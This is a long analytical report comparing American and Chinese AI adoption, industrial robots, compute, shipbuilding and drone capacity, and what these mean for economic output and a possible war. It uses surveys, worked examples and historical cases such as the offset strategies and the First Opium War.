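*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a single source for both countries, which makes its comparison the fairest available. According to that source, 83 per cent of Chinese firms regularly used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American firms. But only 19 per cent of Chinese firms had fully implemented it, by automating or redesigning whole processes, against 24 per cent of American firms.

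Which country is ahead depends on how much a firm gains from partial use. Suppose a firm that uses AI only partly gets a fraction *w* of the benefit of full implementation. If all four percentages are shares of all firms, the two countries score:

- China: 19 + 64*w*
- United States: 24 + 41*w*

China is ahead if *w* is more than about 0.22. Even if partial use were as good as full implementation, China's advantage would be only 1.28 to 1 (83 ÷ 65).

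Figures from different surveys are much less useful. Qian and Liu also cite a report that 15 per cent of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI, less than a fifth of the 83 per cent figure. Surveys can differ this much because one covers large companies and another all firms, or because one counts any use and another only regular use. The American figure of 65 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve staff finding that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The 83 and 65 per cent figures are therefore better evidence of the difference between the countries than of the level of adoption in either.

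| Measure | United States | China | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms regularly using generative AI | 65% | 83% | How widely firms use it |
| Firms that have fully implemented it | 24% | 19% | How thoroughly firms use it |
| Employees who have used it at work | 28% | No matching figure | Nothing about the gap |
| Monthly users of leading AI apps, by developer's country, June 2026 | 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion | Consumer reach, with some people counted more than once |
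| AI investment by firms, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | Capacity being built, not use |

The app figures come from Goujon and colleagues, whose August 2026 report for the research firm Rhodium Group compares the two countries' whole AI industries. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones but reach nearly as many people, probably because an ordinary chat needs little compute. A chip shortage limits long, complex tasks much more than it limits the number of users.

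The investment figures, from JPMorganChase, give a ratio of 5 to 1. Goujon and colleagues put American spending on data centres in 2025 at ten times China's, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. The two estimates probably cover different companies and kinds of spending. Neither measures how much each country's firms use AI, because a data centre may serve foreign customers or train models.

Counting AI users as if they were AI workers is a serious error. Qian and Liu multiply China's 230 million users of generative AI by 65 per cent and put the result, about 150 million "AI agents", into a simulation of the economy. The same method gives the United States about 45 million, less than a third of China's total, although China has only about a seventh of the American stock of chips. Their finding that China could catch up or pull ahead depends partly on this step.

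### The targets of AI Plus

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" plan on 26 August 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues. The plan covers manufacturing, health care, transport, energy and government. It aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 per cent by about the end of the decade.

Goujon and colleagues call the targets vague and hard to quantify. If penetration means the share of firms that regularly use generative AI, China had already passed the 2027 target, with 83 per cent in the survey. If it means the share that have fully implemented it, China was at 19 per cent and would have to more than triple that to reach the target. In his review of Ding's book, the historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. Local officials who must report progress have a reason to choose a generous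 definition.

There seems to be no public count of progress towards the targets, so it has to be judged from narrower evidence. By September 2025, the industry ministry had listed more than 560 industrial uses of private 5G networks, which connect machines and sensors within a factory or port. The ministry selected these examples and started the programme before AI Plus. Robot installations rose by 20 per cent in 2025, but the plan was in force for only the last four months of that year.

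### Robots in Chinese factories

China's industrial base could increase the value of AI most in factories. A system that cuts waste or detects faults is worth more in China because it makes three times as many goods as the United States.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard figures on industrial robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, while the United States installed nearly 38,500 and overtook Japan as the second-largest market. China therefore installed about nine times as many as the United States. The IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, which would take them to between 430,000 and 520,000 a year.

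China is, however, far behind the leading countries in robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026) puts China's density at 166, compared with 1,220 in South Korea and 449 in Germany. The United States ranks eighth in the world, ahead of China. These figures conflict with Goujon and colleagues' claim that China is about to become the world leader per head.

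China had about 2 million robots in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). At a density of 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, that implies about 120 million such workers, compared with roughly 13 million in the United States. Based on these workforce figures, both countries installed about 30 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, but China installed about three times as many as the United States relative to the volume of goods it makes.

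The total number of robots is the best measure of the size of Chinese robot makers' market, and the number per worker is the better test of Ding's claim about adoption. China still has fewer robots per worker than the United States, but it is adding them just as fast per worker.

Chinese companies supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2025. Their sales rose by 15 per cent, but foreign suppliers' sales rose by 27 per cent, so the Chinese share fell from about 57 per cent in 2024. Chinese factories are not yet replacing foreign robots as steadily as the policy of self-reliance would suggest.

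None of these figures measures AI directly. Many industrial robots use no AI and repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A country with many robots has more machines it could improve with AI, but many of them would need new cameras, sensors and control software.

### Humanoids, suppliers and data

Humanoid robots could matter more to the economy because they might work in places designed for people. The best evidence of China's position is its share of the supply chain, which Goujon and colleagues, citing Morgan Stanley estimates, put at 63 per cent. The bank estimates that replacing Chinese components would raise the cost of Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot from $46,000 to $131,000. Chinese firms are also moving into components that are harder to make. Green Harmonic, in Suzhou, makes precision gears for robot joints that reportedly match those of an American competitor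 and cost 30 per cent less.

Having suppliers close together also speeds up design. An engineer in Shenzhen can get a new motor or sensor from a nearby factory, test it and order a different one. The drone maker DJI used this advantage to improve its products quickly and cut costs below those of foreign competitors. These supplier networks have proved hard to move. China's share of world smartphone exports fell only from 50 to 47 per cent between 2017 and 2023, although its manufacturing wages are more than double Vietnam's.

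Factories also produce data on how machines behave, which developers can use to train AI for physical work. Goujon and colleagues describe a possible loop in which data from robots improve AI models, and better models increase robot sales, which produces more data. China's size would help, but only if its factories record the data. Ding found that Chinese factories were slow to install smart sensors and industrial software. Competing firms may also refuse to share their data, and data from one production line may be of little use on another.

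### What holds Chinese adoption back

China may not have enough chips to carry out AI Plus. Small models can run on a phone or a factory machine, but agents that work through long tasks need data centres. In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that China trails the United States in talent, models and applications because it is short of compute. Liang was speaking to potential funders, but his claim fits the survey, in which Chinese firms used AI more widely but less thoroughly.

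Chinese firms also buy little business software. American companies increasingly get AI through programs they already rent for accounting, sales or personnel. Goujon and colleagues count 37 American companies, with combined revenue of nearly $240 billion, that each earn more than $1 billion a year from such software, and no Chinese company that does. Without these programs, a Chinese firm may have to connect AI to its records itself, and those records may be incomplete.

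This weakness could become less important because AI has made software much cheaper to write, so Chinese firms could build their own tools instead of renting programs. China also has no large software companies trying to protect their existing sales. But a firm still needs people who understand its processes well enough to design the tools, and these are the engineers that Ding's theory emphasises.

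Low profit margins also slow adoption. Goujon and colleagues describe China as making more than its consumers can buy and selling some goods below cost to win customers abroad. A manufacturer with little profit has less to spend on technology that may take years to pay off. But fierce competition can also force firms to automate, so the effect probably varies by industry. Large exporters can afford robots more easily than their small suppliers.

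Pressure to protect jobs also limits how fast China can adopt AI. Its official youth unemployment rate was 16.9 per cent in March 2026, and JPMorganChase reports two Chinese court rulings that employers cannot dismiss staff because of AI. If courts apply that rule widely, firms will save less by adopting AI. State-owned companies may be even slower to cut jobs, although they are so large that even small improvements from AI would matter.

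### The American case

The United States has the advantage in services, which make up most of its economy. Its software companies can add AI to products that millions of firms already use, and its cloud companies can supply the compute. Health care alone accounts for nearly a fifth of American GDP, so automating its paperwork could be worth more than large improvements in manufacturing. McKinsey estimates that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 57 per cent of American working hours, but firms are still far from achieving this.

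American firms can also raise far more money. JPMorganChase cites OECD estimates that the United States attracted 75 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025 and China 5 per cent. Chinese state funding narrows the gap, but venture capital is better suited to trying many applications and dropping the ones that fail.

Cheap Chinese models also help American companies adopt AI. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI while its developers' use of it grew rapidly, partly by sending routine work to Chinese open-weight models. It could still use American models for harder work. Chinese companies have less choice, because American companies restrict access to their models in China.

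There is only modest evidence that AI will also help rebuild American manufacturing, which some Americans hope for because robots would make high wages less of a disadvantage. American robot installations rose by about 12 per cent in 2025, but the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes the recovery to the food industry and to sectors outside manufacturing. The car industry, still the largest buyer, installed 1 per cent fewer robots than in 2024.

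A new American robot factory would also need Chinese magnets, batteries and motors. Rare earth mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop, so new supply will do little to reduce this dependence before the 2030s. AI might help design substitutes or plan factories faster, but companies would still have to build them.

### Rhodium's layer-by-layer comparison

Goujon and colleagues divide the AI industry into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications. They convert market shares into scores from 0 to 4 and compare China with a group they call the G7+. The group includes the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

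| Layer | Rating | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | By 2030, China could power more than twice the data-centre capacity the United States could |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC has more than 11 times the advanced capacity of Huawei and SMIC |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | American firms spent ten times as much on data centres in 2025 |
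| AI models | Parity | Chinese models trail by 3 to 14 months, but lead in downloads of open models |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | China matches the G7+ in sales of mobile network equipment |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China had 67% of laptop and tablet exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | All but one of the largest business software companies are in the G7+ |

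The table shows that China leads in the materials and devices AI needs for physical work, while the G7+ leads in the chips, data centres and software it needs for office work. The energy rating somewhat overstates China's position, because Huawei's system needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same compute. Even so, Goujon and colleagues expect chips, rather than power, to limit Chinese data centres in 2030.

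The scores measure who supplies each layer, but a country can adopt a technology it doesn't make. They also treat the G7+ as one side, although its members compete with one another. The United States alone would score lower in devices and in semiconductors, where it relies on Taiwan and the Netherlands.

Goujon and colleagues then imagine two versions of 2035. In "Winning", the United States and its partners keep Chinese equipment out of critical networks and combine their markets so that their suppliers can grow large enough to compete. They also agree on tariffs that rise automatically if China cuts off materials. In "Game Over", Washington acts alone and gives up export controls in trade deals. China makes its own advanced chipmaking machines and sells much of the world cheap robots, vehicles and mobile networks with Chinese AI built in.

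The paper presents the two versions as choices rather than predictions and gives no probabilities. Both depend heavily on whether other countries buy Chinese equipment, because China makes more than it can sell at home. Foreign sales are a good test of who will profit from selling AI-enabled machines, but they are less useful for comparing total output, since Chinese factories can use Chinese robots whether or not foreigners buy them.

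### Worked example: cancelling a tenfold lead

If the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China, and output rose in proportion to AI work, China would need ten times the American adoption rate to get the same benefit. That is impossible once more than 10 per cent of American firms use AI, because China's rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

In practice, extra AI workers add less and less, because physical work limits output. The production function used earlier for 2030 can show how much this helps China. Suppose the United States still has 2.3 billion AI workers, but China has 230 million instead of 155 million, so that the American lead is tenfold. Mental work is again a third of GDP in both countries. Suppose each country spreads its AI workers evenly across its firms, and the ones at firms that don't use AI sit idle. A country's gain is then the share of its firms that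 use AI times the gain it would get if they all did.

| Elasticity of substitution | American gain if all firms use AI | Chinese gain if all firms use AI | Adoption advantage China needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 19% | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 114% | 22% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 204% | 24% | 8.6 |

The last column is the American gain divided by the Chinese gain. An advantage of this size would increase both countries' output by the same percentage, leaving their relative size unchanged.

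China's advantage of 1.28 to 1 in regular use, as measured by the survey, is too small to cancel the lead even in the top row. If China reached 90 per cent and the United States stayed at 65, the advantage would be just under 1.4, about enough at an elasticity of 0.3. At 0.5, China would need to triple its share of firms that fully implement AI, to 61 per cent, while the United States stayed at 24 per cent. American firms are unlikely to stand still given how much they are spending. At an elasticity of 1, China could cancel the lead only if fewer than about 12 per cent of American firms used AI.

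Faster adoption in China is therefore likely to cancel a tenfold American lead in AI chips by itself only if mental work is a poor substitute for physical work and American firms stall in adopting AI. Public opposition, regulation or high prices could cause them to stall. China's chip shortage makes it harder to gain a large enough lead in adoption, because using AI thoroughly takes more compute than using it occasionally.

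China could more plausibly offset the American advantage through its factories. In the table, AI does only mental work. If AI also let China's machines and manual workers do more physical work, with no similar gain in the United States, an increase of about 5 per cent would cancel the American advantage at an elasticity of 0.3, even if both countries adopted AI equally. At an elasticity of 0.5, the increase would have to be about 33 per cent.

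An extra 5 per cent of physical work across the whole Chinese economy is a lot, since it includes farming, construction and transport as well as manufacturing, but it is far easier to imagine than a tenfold advantage in adoption. The comparison also depends on American robots lagging behind, so the most useful figures to watch are robot installations relative to output, the share of robots that use AI, and survey results on how thoroughly firms in both countries use AI.

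## Judging whether AI can replace numbers in war

Even if the United States matched China's total output, it might not match China in a war. American planners have tried before to make up for an opponent's larger forces with better technology. They call this an offset strategy and count three since 1945, although they numbered the first two only in hindsight.

### The three offset strategies

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground forces as the United States and its main allies. President Eisenhower thought tripling American forces in Europe would cripple the economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear weapons, both on the battlefield and against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, but nobody can show that it would have done so without that threat.

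The advantage faded as the Soviet Union built nuclear forces that could survive an attack, which made it hard to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a limited invasion. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had nuclear parity and "about a 3-fold advantage in conventional weapons", as the former defence secretary William Perry recalls in War on the Rocks' *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes*. The first offset therefore lasted about 20 years at most, and the gap in numbers had not narrowed by the end.

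The second offset, from the 1970s, combined guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. Unguided weapons mostly miss. The U.S. Department of War notes that in 1944 about half the bombs dropped by the American Eighth Air Force landed more than 3,500 feet from their targets. An army needs far fewer weapons if they hit their targets. The benefits took most of 20 years to arrive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset*.

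The main evidence that it worked is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in under six weeks. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts coalition losses at 240 out of 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the most accurate published forecast of coalition losses was three times too high.

The lead lasted about two decades after that. CSBA's *The Globalization of Precision Strike* says only the United States could carry out such strikes in distant regions throughout that period. China and Russia have since developed stealth fighters, and guided weapons are now common. The Strategist's *The ephemeral offset strategy* adds that Iraq did not test whether the technology could have made up for Soviet numbers.

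Biddle doubts that technology alone won the war. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944, belonged to units that fought back. American Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights lost fewer tanks than the US Army did in its newest ones. Biddle also used a detailed computer simulation of the battle of 73 Easting that researchers could rerun under different conditions. He concludes that the new weapons worked so well because Iraqi mistakes exposed Iraqi forces to them. Against a more skilful army, coalition casualties would probably have matched or exceeded the forecasts.

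Chinese forces lack recent combat experience, but planners can't count on them to make Iraq's mistakes. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that technology multiplies an advantage in skill, and weaker evidence that it can replace numbers against a capable opponent.

The Pentagon announced the third offset in 2014, under Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work. The strategy emphasised AI and autonomous machines, and the Pentagon tried to bring in technology from commercial companies. The offices that ran it had wound down by 2018. Its focus on competition with China and Russia survived in that year's National Defense Strategy, but the third offset has not yet produced a proven advantage on the battlefield.

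### Where compute would matter in a war

A lead in AI chips helps most if the fighting itself needs large data centres and if a slightly older model is not good enough. The main military uses of AI differ on both points.

| Use | Data centres needed during the fighting? | Would a model half a year old do? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes, to keep finding new flaws | Against weak targets |
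| Intelligence and planning | Yes, but a modest number of chips | For most work |
| Autonomous weapons | Mainly beforehand, for training | Usually |
| Design and production | Mostly beforehand, unless the war is long | Often, because factories are the limit |

**Cyber operations** depend most on compute. An attacker can find software flaws before a war and save them, but defenders will fix many once the attacks begin. Both sides then have to keep searching, and the side with more chips can search more code. An attacker whose model is a few months behind is also at a disadvantage, because a defender with a better model may find and fix a flaw first. But many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for months, and an attacker can exploit those with an older model.

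**Intelligence and planning** need chips throughout a war, because new satellite images and intercepted messages arrive every day, but the demand is limited. At ten AI workers per H100e, a million AI analysts would need 100,000 H100e, or 5 per cent of the chips inside China at the end of 2025. Once both sides can read everything they collect, a sevenfold lead in chips adds little.

A country may not need its own model to use AI in war. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target American naval forces. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's fast-tracked move to other suppliers' systems, which suggests that no single company's model is indispensable.

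**Autonomous weapons** need a model small enough to run on the weapon, since an enemy can jam the radio link to a data centre. Training that model takes compute, but each extra drone needs only a cheap processor. The number of drones a country can build depends on its supply of motors, batteries and explosives.

**Design and production** could benefit from millions of AIs working as engineers to design new weapons or plan factories. Most of that work has to happen before a war to affect its first months, because someone still has to test the designs, make the tools and train the workers.

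### China's capacity to replace losses

The best-known comparison of shipbuilding comes from a US Navy intelligence slide. *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023) reports that the slide puts the capacity of Chinese yards at 23.25 million gross tons and that of American yards at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to 1. The Navy confirmed that the slide was genuine but said it was not meant as a detailed study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding. It is also unclear to what extent the American figure includes commercial yards.

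The ratio is a poor guide to warship production, because most of the Chinese tonnage is merchant ships, which are far simpler to build. The slide attributes more than 70 per cent of Chinese shipbuilding revenue to naval work. But *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025) found that defence brought in only 23 per cent of revenue at China State Shipbuilding Corporation, the state company that builds most of the navy's ships. The share for the whole industry should be lower still, so the slide's figure is probably wrong.

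Funaiole and colleagues identify 12 of this company's yards that are known to build warships. Those yards built 28.1 million gross tons of ships between 2019 and 2024, or about 4.7 million a year, which is 47 times the slide's figure for all American yards. Counting only warships narrows the gap much further.

| Measure | China relative to US |
|---|---|
| Capacity of all shipyards | 232 |
| Output of the 12 Chinese warship yards, against all US capacity | 47 |
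| Destroyers in service that were launched in the past ten years, 2024 count | 2.1 |
| Tonnage of nuclear submarines launched, 2021–2025 | 1.4 |

Breaking Defense's *China's nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026) reports that China launched ten submarines totalling 79,000 tonnes, while the United States launched seven totalling 55,000. The figures come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute.

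The larger ratios matter more in a long war, when China could move workers, docks and steel from merchant ships to warships. Foreign customers buy about three-quarters of the output of the 12 warship yards, and many of those orders would stop in a war. The United States, which built 0.11 per cent of the world's commercial tonnage in 2024, has almost no commercial yards to convert.

Repairs would become a problem sooner. In November 2022, 18 of the 50 American attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it, according to Trevithick. The US Navy has not had to repair many battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War.

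The existing fleets are more evenly matched. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* counted 234 Chinese and 219 American warships in 2024. The United States had 66 nuclear submarines to China's 12. It also had about 9,900 vertical launch cells, the tubes from which ships fire their best missiles, to China's 4,200. If the trend at that time continued, China would have more cells by 2027.

CSIS also cites a study in which the larger fleet won 25 of 28 wars. That record overstates the value of numbers, because countries with larger fleets usually have more money and industry too.

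The number of launch cells in a fleet limits how many missiles it can fire before it has to reload. American ships mostly reload in port. CSIS estimates that reloading at sea would be equivalent to adding 2,016 cells, about 20 per cent more. In a long war, missile stockpiles and how fast factories can replenish them would matter more than the number of cells.

China's advantage is clearer in small drones. CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* puts the Chinese company DJI's share at 80 per cent of the world consumer market and 90 per cent of the American commercial market. Consumer drones differ from military ones but use many of the same parts. According to the Hoover Institution, American and European makers cannot build high-capability drones even in the thousands, while sustained fighting could require tens of thousands.

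China also makes parts for American weapons. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) cites a CSIS finding that the F-35 fighter, the Tomahawk missile and the propulsion system of Virginia-class submarines depend on Chinese rare earth magnets. Stockpiles could cover a short war but not a long one, as in chipmaking.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of whether technology can make up for a larger opponent's numbers. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia and has relied heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using the drone's camera. It aimed to acquire 4.5 million of them in 2025, about 12,000 a day, according to a paper by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025).

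The technology that helped Ukraine was cheap and used little compute. Drone builders combine standard parts and change the design as the enemy adapts. New software that can run on a small processor can help a drone resist jamming or stay on its target after losing contact with the pilot. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that autonomous weapons can substitute for soldiers and shells, but it does little to show that a lead in data centres would help.

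Drone parts come largely from China. RUSI (2025) finds Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors throughout the drones used in Ukraine, though other suppliers are slowly emerging. Chinese components cost about a third as much as Western ones, according to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), an account of a *Financial Times* investigation. Ukrainian engineers work around shortages, while Russian forces appear well supplied. In a war with China, the United States would be fighting the main supplier of these parts.

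The war in Ukraine is a poor guide to some parts of a Pacific war. Most FPV drones fly only tens of kilometres, so they would be useful on the beaches of Taiwan but could not cross the ocean to get there. Ships, submarines and long-range missiles would matter more, and they are much harder to mass-produce than drones.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the essay *Situational Awareness* that these comparisons will soon stop mattering. He expects AI to become superintelligent, meaning much more capable than the best human scientists. He also expects billions of copies to work on military research, where they might achieve a century of progress in less than ten years.

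At that speed, two or three years would bring at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He thinks the coalition was that far ahead in the Gulf War, so he expects a lead of one to three years to be just as decisive. A lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. Robot factories would then give the leading side an advantage in numbers as well as quality, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

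This argument depends mostly on the speed of research. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a seven-month lead, about what America has now, would be worth roughly six years of ordinary military progress. That would be useful but far short of the Gulf War gap. Biddle's findings also suggest that even a lead of 20 or 30 years might not produce such a one-sided result against a skilful opponent.

Aschenbrenner does not think the American lead is safe either. He argues that China could make enough chips of adequate quality, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the best algorithms. Huawei's small output shows that he overestimated how many chips China could make, but the robot factories in his argument would depend on existing industry, where China is ahead.

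**Nuclear deterrence.** One objection is that a country facing defeat could still destroy its opponent's cities with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and shoot down any remaining missiles.

The attack would have to succeed almost completely. If the United States had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of China's eight ballistic-missile submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of destroying all eight. On the same assumption, even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers would leave a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. Missile defence would then have to stop any missiles the survivors fired, and no president could test the whole system beforehand.

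China's submarines are probably its weaker deterrent. Breaking Defense reports that they stay in protected waters and are noisy enough to track, although that assessment relies on an American report from 2009. If China feared losing its nuclear weapons, it could build more of them or prepare to launch on warning of an attack. Preparing to launch on warning would make an accidental war more likely.

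**Slow procurement.** An invention has no military effect until someone builds it in quantity and trains people to use it. In the 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions for nuclear war around weapons it did not yet have, and abandoned the design within a few years. The lead Aschenbrenner describes is much shorter than the time the second offset took to produce results. AI could greatly shorten design and software work, but CSIS thinks the United States will probably face "insurmountable obstacles" to building many more ships in the coming decade. Aschenbrenner's timetable therefore depends on robots that can build factories quickly as well as AI that can invent weapons.

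An opponent can attack the data centres that AI runs on. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that the attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion site in the Emirates linked to OpenAI's Stargate project.

Data centres in the United States are much harder for China to reach, and bombing them would risk nuclear war. Sabotage and cyberattacks on their power supplies are more likely. The largest sites are tempting targets because they hold so much compute. Colossus 2 alone has compute equal to about 8 per cent of the American total at the end of 2025. American companies could spread the work over many sites, which would protect inference better than large training runs.

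### Worked example: one month and several years

In one set of wargames that CSIS cites, China lost 52 major surface warships and the United States lost between 7 and 20. Suppose the two countries fight at sea over Taiwan and lose that many in the first month.

Neither country could build a new warship in that time. The United States would be limited mainly by the number of missiles it had within range, and China by how many ships it could lose before having to stop. Existing AI systems could help both sides find targets, and China would probably have enough chips to run them. American AI would matter most if it made missiles more likely to hit or ships harder to sink.

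After the first month, each side's recovery time is its losses divided by its building rate. Four large Chinese yards built at least 39 naval vessels, totalling 550,000 tons, between 2019 and 2023, according to a CSIS report cited by 19FortyFive. That is about 8 a year. The United States launched roughly one destroyer a year over a similar period, so a fair estimate, including other types, is 2 major surface warships a year.

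China could build warships faster by converting the 12 warship yards entirely to naval work. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that an aircraft carrier takes as much work to build as ten supertankers, though based on prices, the ratio may be nearer 50. A carrier has about half the tonnage of a supertanker, so a ton of warship may take 20 to 100 times as much work as a ton of merchant ship. The work that goes into the 4.7 million tons of ships the yards build each year would then produce 47,000 to 235,000 tons of warships, or about 3 to 17 more ships a year.

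| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ships lost in the first month | 7–20 | 52 |
| Ships built a year at peacetime rates | 2 | 8 |
| Years needed to replace losses | 3.5–10 | 6.5 |
| Ships built a year after converting yards | 2 | 11–24 |
| Years needed to replace losses | 3.5–10 | 2–5 |

At peacetime building rates, China might take longer than the United States to replace its lost ships. With converted yards, it would probably recover first, even after losing several times as many ships. The estimate is rough because Chinese vessels vary in size and converted yards would need time to retrain workers and obtain engines and weapons. Few of the extra ships would arrive in the first two years. American missiles could also hit the yards, most of which are on the coast.

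In a war lasting several years, the United States would run short of shipyards, skilled workers and parts before it ran short of AI. China would more likely be limited by damage to its shipyards and by shortages of imported oil and, for cyber operations and weapons research, advanced chips. American computing power would also grow more slowly if the war cut off chip supplies from Taiwan.

Allied shipyards could help more than additional chips. Japan and South Korea together delivered 40 per cent of the world's ships in 2023, but American law restricts building US warships abroad. AI could contribute most by reducing losses at the start of a war. If better defences cut American losses from 20 ships to 7, the United States would avoid having to replace 13 ships, which would take it more than six years to build.

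## Past cases where an industrial lead outweighed size

Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people in 1820, yet by 1860 it made about as many manufactured goods as China. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could open a gap between countries like the one industry opened in the nineteenth century. Past cases can't settle that question, but they can help check estimates of output and war that nobody has yet been able to test.

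### Choosing the cases

The main error in arguing from history is picking the case that suits the conclusion. Someone who expects a lead in chips to outweigh China's size will cite Britain, and someone who doesn't will cite Japan's electronics industry. A list of cases that all end the same way is a sign of this error.

Cases should be chosen by a rule fixed before looking at the outcomes. Here, a case qualifies if the leader was clearly ahead of a larger rival in making important industrial goods, the rival had at least a quarter more people, and the outcome is known. Britain qualifies against China, the United States and Germany, and Japan qualifies against the United States. The Cold War does not qualify, because the Soviet Union had only about 15 per cent more people than the United States.

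For each case, an analyst should ask how large the lead was, how much larger the rival was, whether the lead turned into power, and what ended it. Four cases are too few to estimate odds from, especially as Britain appears in three of them.

### Britain's share of the world, 1750 to 1913

From the 1760s, British manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning and James Watt greatly improved the steam engine. In the ChinaTalk interview, Ding attributes Britain's industrial lead more to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the rest of the economy. He thinks Britain managed this better than France or the Netherlands because its ordinary mechanics had more technical knowledge.

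The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these figures, in per cent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

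Bairoch also made an index of manufacturing per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. According to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, Britain's index rose from 10 in 1750 to 64 in 1860, while China's fell from 8 to 4. Dividing each country's share of world manufacturing by its index gives China about 16 times Britain's population in 1860. Britain matched China's total output because it produced about 16 times as much per person.

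China's decline accounts for part of that result. If Chinese output per person had stayed at 8, Britain would have made half as much as China in 1860 and caught up near the end of the century.

The Chinese figures are the weakest part of the comparison, because nobody counted what millions of hand weavers and potters produced. O'Brien and Deng argue that the available Chinese data cannot support a long series of GDP estimates, or arguably even of population estimates. The apparent halving of Chinese output per person may therefore be partly due to an error in the starting figure. The British, American and German figures for the late nineteenth century are much more reliable.

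Britain's rise looks less dramatic when measured by GDP, because GDP includes farming and services. The economist Angus Maddison put Britain's share of world GDP at about 5 per cent in 1820, 9 per cent in 1870 and 8 per cent in 1913, and China's at about 33, 17 and 9 per cent. Broadberry, an economic historian, notes that much of Maddison's data from before 1870 was guesswork. Even allowing for large errors, Britain became powerful without having a larger economy than China's.

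Britain, which Davidson cites as a precedent, also never came close to outgrowing the rest of the world combined. Its share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23 per cent, less than half of what he thinks a country would need.

### The First Opium War

The First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, is the most direct test of whether an industrial lead can outweigh a larger population. China had seized British merchants' opium to suppress the trade, and Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and wider access to Chinese ports.

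The British fleet that reached China in June 1840 had 16 warships, four armed steamers and about 4,000 fighting men, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures, a history project. By 1842 the force had grown to about 12,000. The Hoover Institution puts total British strength over the war at nearly 20,000. China had 800,000 soldiers on paper but mobilised only about 100,000, which often took several months.

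An 1847 report to the British government counted 69 British deaths in combat in the First Opium War and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000, including wounded. Disease killed far more of the British than the Chinese army did. British hospitals recorded 448 deaths in the second half of 1840 alone.

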